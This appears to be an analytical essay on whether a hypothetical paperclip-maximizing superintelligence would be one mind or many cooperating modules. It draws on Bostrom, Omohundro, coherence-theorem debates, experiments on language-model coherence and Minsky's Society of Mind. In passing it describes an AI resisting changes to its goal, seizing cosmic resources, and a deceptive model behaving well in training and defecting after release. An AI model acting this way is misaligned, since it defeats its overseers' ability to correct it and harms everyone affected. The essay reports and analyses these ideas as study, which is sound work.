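# One Mind or Many: Monolithic and Modular Architectures for a Mature Optimizer

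## What the question asks: one mind or many behind a single goal

A mature optimizer is a hypothetical artificial system that pursues one fixed goal at planetary or cosmic scale and has little left to gain from redesigning itself. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Almost any other goal could take the place of paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that paperclips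 were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional load, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, energy and spacecraft are instrumental ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Nearly all would have reason to seek better technology and more resources, and to keep their final goal as it is, since a machine that stops pursuing paperclips will make fewer of them. Even a trivial goal could therefore lead an agent to act on a cosmic scale. Bostrom expected a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, to send out self-replicating probes.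 Its infrastructure would spread in a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

None of this determines the machine's internal design. Bostrom's 2003 definition allows a superintelligence to run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, but it does require some integration. He excluded corporations and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He left open how many minds there would be. Copies of a digital mind cost almost nothing once the hardware exists, so there could soon be a great many, but efficiency might favour a single super-intellect with all the computing power. By 2012 he was suggesting that advanced software agents, able to swap memories and download skills, might form a "functional soup" in which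 it makes little sense to count minds by body or personality. He thought final values would, for some purposes, be a better way to tell one process from another. By that standard, a galaxy full of machines that share one final goal would count as a single process.

A mature optimizer can be built in two broad ways. In a monolithic architecture, one process holds the goal and the relevant knowledge and makes the decisions. In a modular architecture, separable parts do different work and exchange limited information. Some of these parts may be subagents, meaning that they choose actions towards an aim. A module that only detects defects in steel wire is not a subagent, because it doesn't choose actions.

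### Why anyone looks inside a paperclip maximizer

Much of the interest in this question comes from a dispute over what a future without humans would be worth. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of software through rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone and took humanity's place, given that humans had predecessors too. Google's co-founder Larry Page, in a conversation with Elon Musk that the *New York Times* reported, looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best of them winning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone on the current course, cite both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they too care about alien and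 artificial minds, but object that the first superintelligence probably would not care about such minds and would make everything within its reach alike.

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different outcomes that people group together as AI catastrophe, gives a numerical estimate for a view between these. A successor species close to humans in temperament, with a start in human culture and humanlike rewards, might realise 70% of the value the universe could hold for us, even if it had wiped us out. A paperclip maximizer would leave "meaningless squiggles". The essay presents the 70% as a subjective figure and calls deliberately engineering such an outcome an atrocity.

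Anyone drawn to a view like this has reason to ask about architecture. Even if the paperclips are all alike, a machine that mines planets, designs probes and guards its territory might need many specialised parts, and those parts might differ, argue and learn from one another. If so, the paperclip future would contain much more thought than its product suggests. Architecture also matters for prediction, because if the parts can come into conflict, the whole may not keep pursuing one goal.

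### The exchange about shards

Udell's forum post *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* opens with an exchange on this question. A questioner, apparently the user agentofuser, asked Yudkowsky to suppose that all humans are dead. The questioner then asked whether he still expected a "boring paperclip kind of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to consume all reachable resources, and whether there was any chance that "inscrutable large float vectors and lightspeed coordination difficulties" would produce "godshatter AGI shards" that humans might find amusing or cool. Yudkowsky answered, "Yep and nope respectively. That's not how anything works." Float vectors are the long lists of numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. Godshatter is Yudkowsky's word for the many separate drives that evolution left in humans in place of a single one.

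The answer comes without reasons, and Udell tried to supply them by explaining why training wouldn't produce even a near miss, a system that loses some of what humans value and keeps the rest. Udell starts from a passage in Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) about mesa-optimizers, which are goal-seeking systems that some other search process has produced, as evolution produced human brains. Evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) don't understand their own objectives, and they settle on the first internal goal that works moderately well. Evolution could give our ancestors a sex drive, which even a reptile can have, but not the goal of spreading their alleles, a concept no reptile has. Udell adds that models with nearly human values are complicated and make up a minute share of the models that would do well in training,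 while far simpler models perform just as well. A search that favours simple models will therefore stop at one of the simpler ones. Udell compares hoping for a near miss to hoping that puddles on a countertop will reassemble into ice cubes.

This argument is about which goal training produces, so it bears on the questioner's float vectors but does not address the coordination difficulties. A system with a dull goal could still have parts that disagree about how to reach it, so the post does not fully justify Yudkowsky's "nope".

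The commenters mostly went after the account of training. One denied that real machine learning follows a pure preference for simplicity. If a model reliably acquires the goal that its training rewards, the commenter thought, current methods favour simple models subject to a cap on running time. If it does not, history matters: a goal-seeking process that arises early can steer later training so as to keep itself in place, and the finished system might retain a plurality of nonhuman values. This is the objection with the most bearing on architecture, because it would put several aims inside one system. It is also a conjecture, and the comment offers no experiment in its support. (Some theorists hold that self-improvement would press such a plurality into one goal anyway.)

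Another commenter suggested that human values may be less peculiar than they look, a by-product of curiosity and power-seeking that other minds could share. The commenter also doubted the idea of an all-powerful agent with a fixed goal, since human values don't seem to work that way. Bostrom had already granted this about humans in the 2003 paper, where he described our motives as a "complicated evolved mental ecology" in which there may be no top goal. He said that his argument for stable goals applies to a system that has a top goal by design.

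A third objection, from engineering, was that near misses are common when people aim at something, and a rover bound for Mars can easily just miss it. The reply was that a deceptive model can behave in training as if it had the intended goal and then pursue an unrelated one after release. The objector answered that such a failure resembles a crash on the launch pad, and that designers would probably have some technique against it. There was also disagreement about what counts as "interesting". Some people find warp drives and Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around a star) cool in themselves, so almost any space-faring machine would qualify. But according to a clarification in the thread, "interesting" meant valuable in some respect by human standards, and efficient behaviour on a large scale may turn out to be very boring.

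On the coordination half of the question, Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) defends the answer that Yudkowsky rejected, that any singleton would break into rival sub-agencies even if they all agreed on ultimate values. It argues that specialisation creates agencies with their own practical incentives, as it does with intelligence services, military branches and powerful cities. Uncertainty creates more of them, because rival technologies may need full-scale trials, which then compete for space and materials. Because a singleton has no outside enemy to hold its factions together, each seeks independence, and only the values that help win the resulting wars survive.

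The comparison with military branches is weaker than it looks, because officers who fight for their branch's budget have careers and loyalties of their own and never shared a single final goal. A foundry module whose only final goal was the total number of paperclips would give up its energy to a probe factory whenever that would lead to more paperclips. The two might disagree about whether it would, but they would be disagreeing about facts rather than goals. Palladium's conclusion depends on the further premise that parts come to pursue their own survival or growth for its own sake. That would be value drift, a gradual change in a part's aims away from those of the whole. A mature optimizer would have strong reason to prevent this drift but might not be able to, and prevention would be harder if signals between its parts took years to arrive.

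### Four things that "unified" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unified", which can refer to at least four properties. A system's parts may all serve one goal. One controller may make the decisions that the parts carry out. The parts may share one body of knowledge, and they may be copies of one design. Familiar collectives have these properties in different combinations.

| | One goal | One controller | Shared knowledge | One design |
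|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Largely | Yes | No | No |
| Ant colony | In effect | No | Only local signals | Largely |
| Market | No | No | Mainly prices | No |

An army in wartime works towards objectives that its high command sets. But the command does not know what each patrol can see, secrecy keeps one unit's plans from another, and a field hospital has little in common with an artillery battery. Workers in an ant colony all help the colony reproduce, and they are close relatives with similar bodies, but no ant is in charge. The queen lays eggs and gives no orders, and each worker responds to scent trails and to the ants it meets. Although traders in a market have their own aims, information and ways of doing business, prices coordinate them well enough to feed a city.

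The remaining combinations are easy to find. Opposing lawyers who work from the same case file share knowledge but have opposite goals. Two copies of one chess program playing each other have the same design, and each plays to beat the other.

The description of a mature optimizer specifies only a single goal. A monolithic architecture adds one controller and one body of knowledge. Both require the system's parts to coordinate, which takes time and computation and loses information, increasingly so as the parts get farther apart. Whether the parts share a design is a separate choice. A system could use identical modules that each make their own decisions, or put a thousand different machines under one planner. So a system could be "one mind" in the sense of having a single goal without having a single controller, a single body of knowledge or identical parts.

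### Heterogeneity, debate and culture

Internal heterogeneity means lasting differences among a system's parts in skill, knowledge, method or aim. For example, a paperclip maximizer with ironworks in two distant star systems is heterogeneous in method if one keeps smelting ore with electric arcs and the other with focused starlight. Two data centres whose records differ only for the second before an update arrives don't count, because the difference doesn't last.

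Internal debate is an exchange in which parts that reached different conclusions give each other reasons and may change their conclusions. The two ironworks debate if each sends the other its reasons for preferring its own furnace, and either might switch because of those reasons. They are not debating if a central planner compares their output and orders a switch. A hundred modules are not debating either if they submit answers and a counter picks the most common one.

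Culture consists of practices or beliefs that parts learn from one another, that persist, and that can differ between groups of parts. Furnaces that differ only because each ironworks has adapted separately to its local ore make the system heterogeneous without giving it a culture. But if new ironworks copy their neighbours' furnaces, so that one region comes to use arcs and the other starlight, and the difference persists, there are two cultures. Factory settings do not count, because no part learned them from another. An efficient system would have reason to eliminate the worse of two practices, unless comparing them used more resources than it saved. It would have no reason to remove either of two equally good practices, so a culture is most likely to survive where the alternatives are nearly tied.

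Varied methods are weak evidence of varied aims. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns, because its final goal stays the same. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that cares only about eating tasty cheesecake and cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years and an entire galaxy on experiments, never trying the same cheesecake twice, and then turn every remaining galaxy into the best cheesecake it found. The variety served a single goal and ended when more exploration stopped helping. A mature optimizer is by definition near that point, so experiment is a poor source of lasting differences among its parts. Specialised work and local conditions are better candidates, since they remain when there is nothing more to discover. Even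 if every cheesecake is identical, the system may need very different machines to make them.

Neither kind of variety implies consciousness or value. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best humans without being happy or sad about it. In a parable by Soares, in the supplement on nonhuman values, an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows in which no two utterances are alike, and nobody exists to watch them. The parable shows that complexity and experience are separate questions, though it doesn't prove anything about what a real system would feel. The successor species in *Varieties of Doom* gets its 70% because of its humanlike rewards and its start in human culture, and a paperclip maximizer with a thousand conflicting modules could lack both.

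## The single utility maximizer

The best-known reason to expect one goal, whatever mixture of drives a system starts with, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, which he took from John von Neumann's work on economics. By "architecture" he meant a way of making decisions, which leaves open how many parts make them. As he explained in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), such a system has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a set of probabilities P for what each action would lead to. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

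$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

and revises its probabilities as it observes what happens. Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. One mine holds enough iron for exactly 100 paperclips, and another offers an even chance of 300 or none. The machine picks the risky mine, because half of 300 is 150.

### From self-improvement to one goal

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro reached this design in steps. A system that chooses actions by their effect on its goal will sooner or later consider changing its own software, since a faster algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a bad edit could do lasting damage. If an edit accidentally turned a machine that loves books into one that burns them, all its later actions would work against its current goal. The machine therefore has reason to study its own workings before it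 edits them, to write its goal down explicitly (the designers may have left it buried in an algorithm) and to protect that goal from accidents and outsiders. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro described these as tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

He allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents, so that the system must edit them to satisfy it. A system might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and let a rival see this as a deterrent. None of these matters much for a paperclip maximizer without rivals, whose goal fits in a line of code.

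Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, considered a further worry, that an intelligent system might swap its goal for an easier one. Whether it would do so depends largely on which goal it uses to judge the swap. A machine that judges the swap by how many paperclips it expects to result will refuse, for the reason Bostrom gave. By contrast, Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins, and which can therefore stop playing and raise the number directly.

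The argument also has to show that the goal will be consistent. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago with 100 dollars and each trip costs a dollar, it will pay to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it has 97 dollars and still prefers New York. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would have to score both higher and lower than Chicago. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

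Natural selection and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its weaknesses in advance, and Omohundro expected it to remove every irrationality except those that would take too many resources to fix. It could therefore keep circular preferences that do no harm because nobody ever offers the trades that would exploit them.

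Groups easily develop cyclic preferences. Omohundro remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between rational parts. For example, three modules might vote on where to go. One ranks the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago; another, New York, Chicago, Memphis; and the third, Chicago, Memphis, New York. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three modules prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis, so majority votes would keep the whole system travelling between the cities in a circle.

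### Committees with vetoes

A different voting rule avoids this. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a committee that changes course only if no member objects. Suppose one of its two members prefers pepperoni pizza, the other prefers mushroom, and both prefer either one to plain. The committee will swap a plain pizza for either topping, but after that, one member will always block a swap for the other topping. Nobody can drain the committee's money through repeated trades, because its trades never form a cycle. But it doesn't rank the two toppings, and it isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would swap for any small bonus. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and no ordinary utility function describes them.

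Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any set of preferences without cycles, although infinitely many options may require infinitely many members. His main real-world example was a financial market. Traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders got rich earlier. If he was right, a stable mind that nobody can exploit could consist of many subagents with different aims.

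Four years later, persuaded by Soares, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagined themselves choosing a pizza together, with these utilities for the toppings on which they differ:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. They can do better with a contract in which each gives up a veto, with a lottery to ensure that neither gives up too much.

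For example, suppose that on 20 evenings they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and on 40 other evenings they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, they eat 20 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy pizzas, worth 140 to David and 80 to John. If both gave up their vetoes on every evening, John's total would rise to 140 but David's would stay at 140, so David would have no reason to sign. Instead, they agree that John will always give up his veto and that a coin toss will decide whether David does. On average they now eat 40 anchovy pizzas and 20 pepperoni pizzas, so pepperoni has replaced all the mushroom. This is worth 160 to David and 100 to John, a gain of 20 each.

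Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal like this is available whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. If no such trio exists, the system's choices already fit a utility function. A committee that keeps taking good deals should therefore end up as a single maximizer.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem forces this outcome. He went through the results that people cite for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The most famous, by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's choices fit expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions:

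- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem does not mention losses or exploitation. Other results do, but they either restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, or assume from the start that its preferences are complete. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation.

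An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Such an agent could fall into a money pump by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for a slightly worse egg, but its preferences don't compel it to make the second trade. It can keep the album by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

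The pizza committee also loses by refusing anchovy and so missing a later chance of pepperoni, but planning ahead helps here too. If the members know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, they can accept both trades as a package. If they only think it likely, they can treat the first trade as a gamble and compare that gamble with what they have. Either way, they don't need to decide what anchovy is worth in general. An agent that plans well can therefore keep incomplete preferences, and I see no theorem in this dispute that rules them out.

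Wentworth and Lorell have the better case about incentives. Committee members who block each other's trades lose something they both want. A joint plan recovers it, whether they reach the plan by contract or by foresight. The more trades the plan covers, the more the committee will behave like a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument is not rigorous and assumes shared beliefs. Members who expect different offers may find no lottery that suits both, although they might bet with each other on which offers will come. A contract also needs enforcement, and keeping subagents loyal takes resources.

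For a mature optimizer, this dispute is mostly about how it came to have one goal. Modules that all maximize paperclips have no conflicting preferences to bargain over. If a young system had several aims, a contract could merge them without discarding any. For example, the contract between Wentworth and Lorell ranks the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which matches neither man's own ranking. A merged goal could be a complicated compromise, so the argument for a single goal doesn't show that the goal would be as simple as maximizing paperclips.

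### Coherence in current models

Experiments testing whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable have had mixed results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected models' preferences between pairs of outcomes and checked how well a utility function could reproduce them. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the paper represented the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number. Larger models had more transitive and more complete preferences, and the utility function fitted those preferences better.

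*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. Every bell curve has a spread of 1, so the probability p that a model prefers x to y depends only on d, the gap between the average utilities of the two items:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns the gap into a probability. If x's average is one point higher than y's, the model should choose x about 76% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 92%. A fitting program adjusts the averages until they match the recorded choices as closely as possible. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same approach to questions about schooling, also tests directly for Omohundro's loop by drawing items in threes and counting how often a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

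In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked at models' mistakes instead of their stated preferences. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is scatter among answers. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions.

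Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than those with less, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer minimizing a simple mathematical function, and variance came to dominate the error as the networks grew.

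Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.02, and a larger one has 0.01 for each. The larger model has a lower total error (0.02 rather than 0.08) and half the variance, but twice the error-incoherence (0.5 rather than 0.25).

The two findings are compatible, since a model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming task. *Utility Engineering* mildly supports Omohundro's argument, while the result on long tasks is a reason not to assume that intelligent systems act consistently. But his argument relies on a system finding and repairing its own inconsistencies, and neither experiment let a model do that. A mature optimizer would have had a very long time to make these repairs. Hägele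 and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduces error-incoherence, so a system made of many parts could act more consistently than any one of them.

### Many hypotheses under one goal

Even a perfectly coherent agent can contain many competing hypotheses. The standard mathematical ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000 and which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program can express, and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus L, where L is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. After each observation, AIXI multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation. If the longer hypothesis assigned it 0.8 and the shorter 0.1, the two now have equal weight.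 AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight.

The ideal single agent contains infinitely many incompatible models of the world and uses a central formula to weigh them all. The models only make predictions. They don't act or exchange reasons with each other, so they are neither subagents nor participants in a debate.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, comes closer to a society. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. It simulates a market in which traders buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if a statement turns out to be true, so a price of ten cents means a probability of 10%. Each trader is a small program with its own strategy. A trader whose strategy exploits a real pattern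 makes money, which gives it more influence on later prices. Each day the algorithm sets prices at which the traders as a group can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. In the long run, no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum.

The traders do choose actions, and they differ permanently in method, but their trades determine only what the whole system believes. A paperclip maximizer could use such a market to estimate which furnace design will work best without letting any trader influence whether it makes paperclips. Neither AIXI nor logical induction is a practical design, since both ignore the computation needed to run so many hypotheses or traders, but they show that a single goal can coexist with a great deal of internal disagreement about facts.

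When computational resources are limited, the system has to decide how much to give each module. In the Stanford lecture, Omohundro addressed this with his "Resource Balance Principle". At the best allocation, a little more of any resource would raise expected utility by the same amount whichever module received it. If a resource would raise expected utility more in one module than in another, the system should shift more of it to that module until the difference disappears.

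Suppose two programs share 40 units of memory. With m units, the first takes 900/m seconds and the second takes 100/m seconds. An equal split gives times of 45 and 5 seconds, for a total of 50. Giving the first program 30 units and the second 10 reduces the total to 40 seconds. One more unit would then save either program about a second, so moving memory between them would not reduce the total further. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to processors, network connections, the time a system spends on learning, and the sizes of hearts and lungs.

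A designer can use the principle to decide how large each part of a system should be, once the system has parts. Parts that do unequal work should differ in size, and a module that never contributed enough to justify its resources would lose them. The principle doesn't specify whether one planner should calculate the allocation or modules should bid for memory in an internal market. A system that converged on Omohundro's "architecture" could therefore still be monolithic or modular.

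### When exploration stops paying

The same accounting applies to the search for new ideas. Every agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring, which may turn up a better method, and exploiting the best method it already knows. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argued that boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, and that humans now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would not value novelty for its own sake. It would assign some resources to looking for better ways to mine stars and make paperclips, while always using the most efficient method found so far. Like the superintelligence that experiments with cheesecake, it would shift resources from the search to production once the search yielded little.

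The economist Robin Hanson replied that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they seek novelty mainly as a sign of status. He may be right about people, but his objection doesn't address the argument about the machine. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* lists creativity among the drives of a self-improving system. This probably doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because the drive comes from the usefulness of new concepts and devices and should weaken as useful discoveries run out.

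The search for better methods could take a long time, because small improvements are valuable on a cosmic scale. If a system has enough material for 10^40 paperclips, a method that wastes one part in a billion less yields another 10^31. The search could still occupy only a small part of the system, since a discovery made in one place can spread to every factory. A mature optimizer might keep a few research modules running for millions of years while the rest of its machinery repeated the same tasks.

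Variety of opinion would shrink along with the search. As evidence accumulates, AIXI shifts weight to the hypotheses that predict well, and in logical induction the traders with bad strategies lose their money. Disagreement lasts longest where evidence is scarce or the calculations are too hard to finish. A paperclip maximizer that had solved its main engineering problems might have very little disagreement left about furnace design but still have rival forecasts of when a particular star will flare.

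## Minsky's society of mind

Logical induction can combine the opinions of many traders because they all bet in the same currency. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described a mind whose parts have much less in common. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to need any thought, and that intelligence comes from the connections between them. He insisted on mindless parts because a theory that explains intelligence by an intelligent component leaves that component unexplained. He compared such theories to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

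Most of these agents are too simple to count as subagents. They do one fixed job, or they switch other agents on and off. Anything like choice appears only when many of them work together.

### Builder, level by level

Minsky's main example is Builder, the part of a child's mind that makes towers from blocks. A version of it ran on a robot. In the late 1960s, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They and their students then spent several years writing the hundreds of small programs the robot needed.

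Builder activates three agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a spare block. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to grip it. Put uses Move to carry the block to the top of the tower and Release to let go. Agents further down work the muscles and joints.

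Builder contains a few switches and no knowledge of towers, but from outside, Builder and everything under it seem to know how to build a tower. Minsky calls a process an "agent" when viewed from inside and an "agency" when viewed from outside, so the same process can be both.

The chain of command is not always strict, because two agents can each work for the other. If one block hides another, See can't detect how many there are until Move pushes the front one aside, and Move can't do that safely until See has checked for obstacles. Minsky also doubted that a mind needs a centre of control at the top. The child in his example has none of the four kinds of unity: playing, eating and sleeping are separate aims, nothing is permanently in charge, knowledge stays close to the agents that learned it, and the agents come in many designs.

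### Memory, managers and monitors

Minsky proposed that such a mind reuses what worked before through K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". A K-line is an agent that attaches itself to the other agents that are active when the mind solves a problem. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again. Minsky borrowed an illustration from a student, Kenneth Haase. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will have red marks on it, and next time you can take out all the red tools at the start.

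Old solutions seldom fit new problems exactly. Someone who learned to build towers and now wants to build a house can still use the agents Find, Get and Put, but has little use for the rules about when a tower is finished or the grip that suits a toy block. K-lines therefore attach firmly to agents at a middle level of detail and weakly to those above and below. The weakly attached agents are overridden if they conflict with the current task.

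More skills don't help if the mind uses the wrong one, and Minsky argued that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing existing skills. He called this Papert's principle and illustrated it with an experiment on children. When an experimenter pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, young children usually say there is more water. Minsky explains this with three agents. Tall reports "more" because the water is higher, Thin reports "less" because the jar is narrower, and Confined reports "the same" because nobody added or removed any water. In a young child, Tall has priority. An older child has acquired two managers, Appearance, which oversees Tall and Thin, and History, which oversees Confined. When Tall and Thin conflict, Appearance reports nothing, so History decides and the child answers correctly. The child would do worse if the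 managers grouped Tall with Confined instead.

Some agents prevent mistakes. A suppressor blocks an action once the bad idea behind it has occurred, while a censor acts earlier and interrupts the states of mind that usually lead to the idea. For example, a suppressor could stop a child's hand as it reaches for the bottom block of a tower, and a censor could keep the child from thinking of that block as spare.

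Minsky also suggested dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, and the B-brain senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain can notice that the A-brain is repeating itself and make it try something else without understanding what the A-brain is trying to do, much as a management consultant can help a firm without knowing its trade. But such a monitor may interrupt useful work that is repetitive, such as adding up a long column of numbers.

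### Takeover instead of argument

The child's mind also contains Wrecker, which likes to knock towers down. Builder and Wrecker both work under an agency called Play-with-Blocks, and they can conflict over whether the tower is high enough yet. Minsky's principle of noncompromise states that the longer such a conflict lasts, the weaker their superior becomes against its own rivals. Play-with-Blocks may lose control to Play-with-Dolls. If the trouble continues, Play as a whole weakens, and Eat or Sleep takes over. Nobody has decided whether the tower was high enough. (Wrecker may still get its way, because once Play no longer restrains it, one kick is enough.)

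Minsky chose this rule because his agents are too limited to negotiate. He thought most pairs of agents can't communicate at all, since each specialised part of the brain represents things in its own way. Small agents' signals are difficult to translate because they have too few meanings. For example, a signal that means only "close the hand" has no equivalent in an agent that compares heights. One part of the mind also can't read another's memories.

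Minsky's theory contains very little internal debate, because debate requires parts that give each other reasons, and his agents rarely do. Builder and Wrecker have different aims, while Tall, Thin and Confined disagree about a fact, but neither group exchanges reasons. Tall never learns why it was wrong. A manager ignores it, and Tall would make the same mistake again without the manager.

Minsky allowed an exception for larger agencies, which might become versatile enough to bargain. He imagined Builder asking Wrecker to wait for one more block because the crash would be louder. This is a small but real argument, since it gives Wrecker a reason to delay its kick. He explained that his early chapters feature so much competition because switching between alternatives takes only simple machinery, while cooperation and compromise need more complex ways to interact. A mature optimizer could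 support that more complex machinery. If its parts still settled conflicts by takeover, it would probably be because the benefits of arguing didn't justify the resources required.

Noncompromise would be a crude rule for a system with one goal. Suppose two mining modules disagree about where to dig. Under the rule, mining as a whole would lose resources to another activity, such as shipbuilding, no matter how many paperclips depended on the mine. A long deadlock is some evidence that effort would be more useful elsewhere, but a planner could consider that evidence without automatically shifting resources.

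### Does a powerful mind need many methods?

According to *The Society of Mind*, the power of intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." One argument for this is that a perfectly general method exists but is too slow to be practical. If a machine can recognise a solution to a problem, it can solve the problem by generating every possible answer and testing each one. To bridge a stream, it could try every way of nailing boards together. But by Minsky's rough count there are a thousand ways to attach two boards, a million to attach three and a billion to attach four, so finding a bridge that worked would take inconceivably long.

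Practical methods avoid most of this search by using knowledge about a particular kind of problem, and different kinds of knowledge need different representations. It is easier for a lawyer to learn another area of law than to learn to read an orchestral score. Minsky and Papert met the same difficulty with their robot, which could rarely identify a block's shape by vision alone. It also needed knowledge of what sorts of objects were likely to be there and touch sensors in its fingers to check.

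A critic could reply that this describes evolved brains. Evolution can't scrap a brain and start again, and Minsky expected the mind to be full of "evolution's countless tricks". He wrote that the human skull contains hundreds of kinds of computers, which developed over hundreds of millions of years and have no common code. He also suggested that a growing brain keeps an old system running while it builds a replacement around it. A mature optimizer, by contrast, could shut down a module, redesign it and give all its modules a common language.

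The reply is more convincing about the lack of a common language than about the variety of methods. Any system with limited computation has to avoid exhaustive search, whatever its history, and the best shortcut for designing a furnace is unlikely to be the best one for steering a probe. Omohundro's argument doesn't remove the need for shortcuts, because a machine that maximizes expected utility still has to estimate the results of its actions.

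### Sotala's case for parallel subagents

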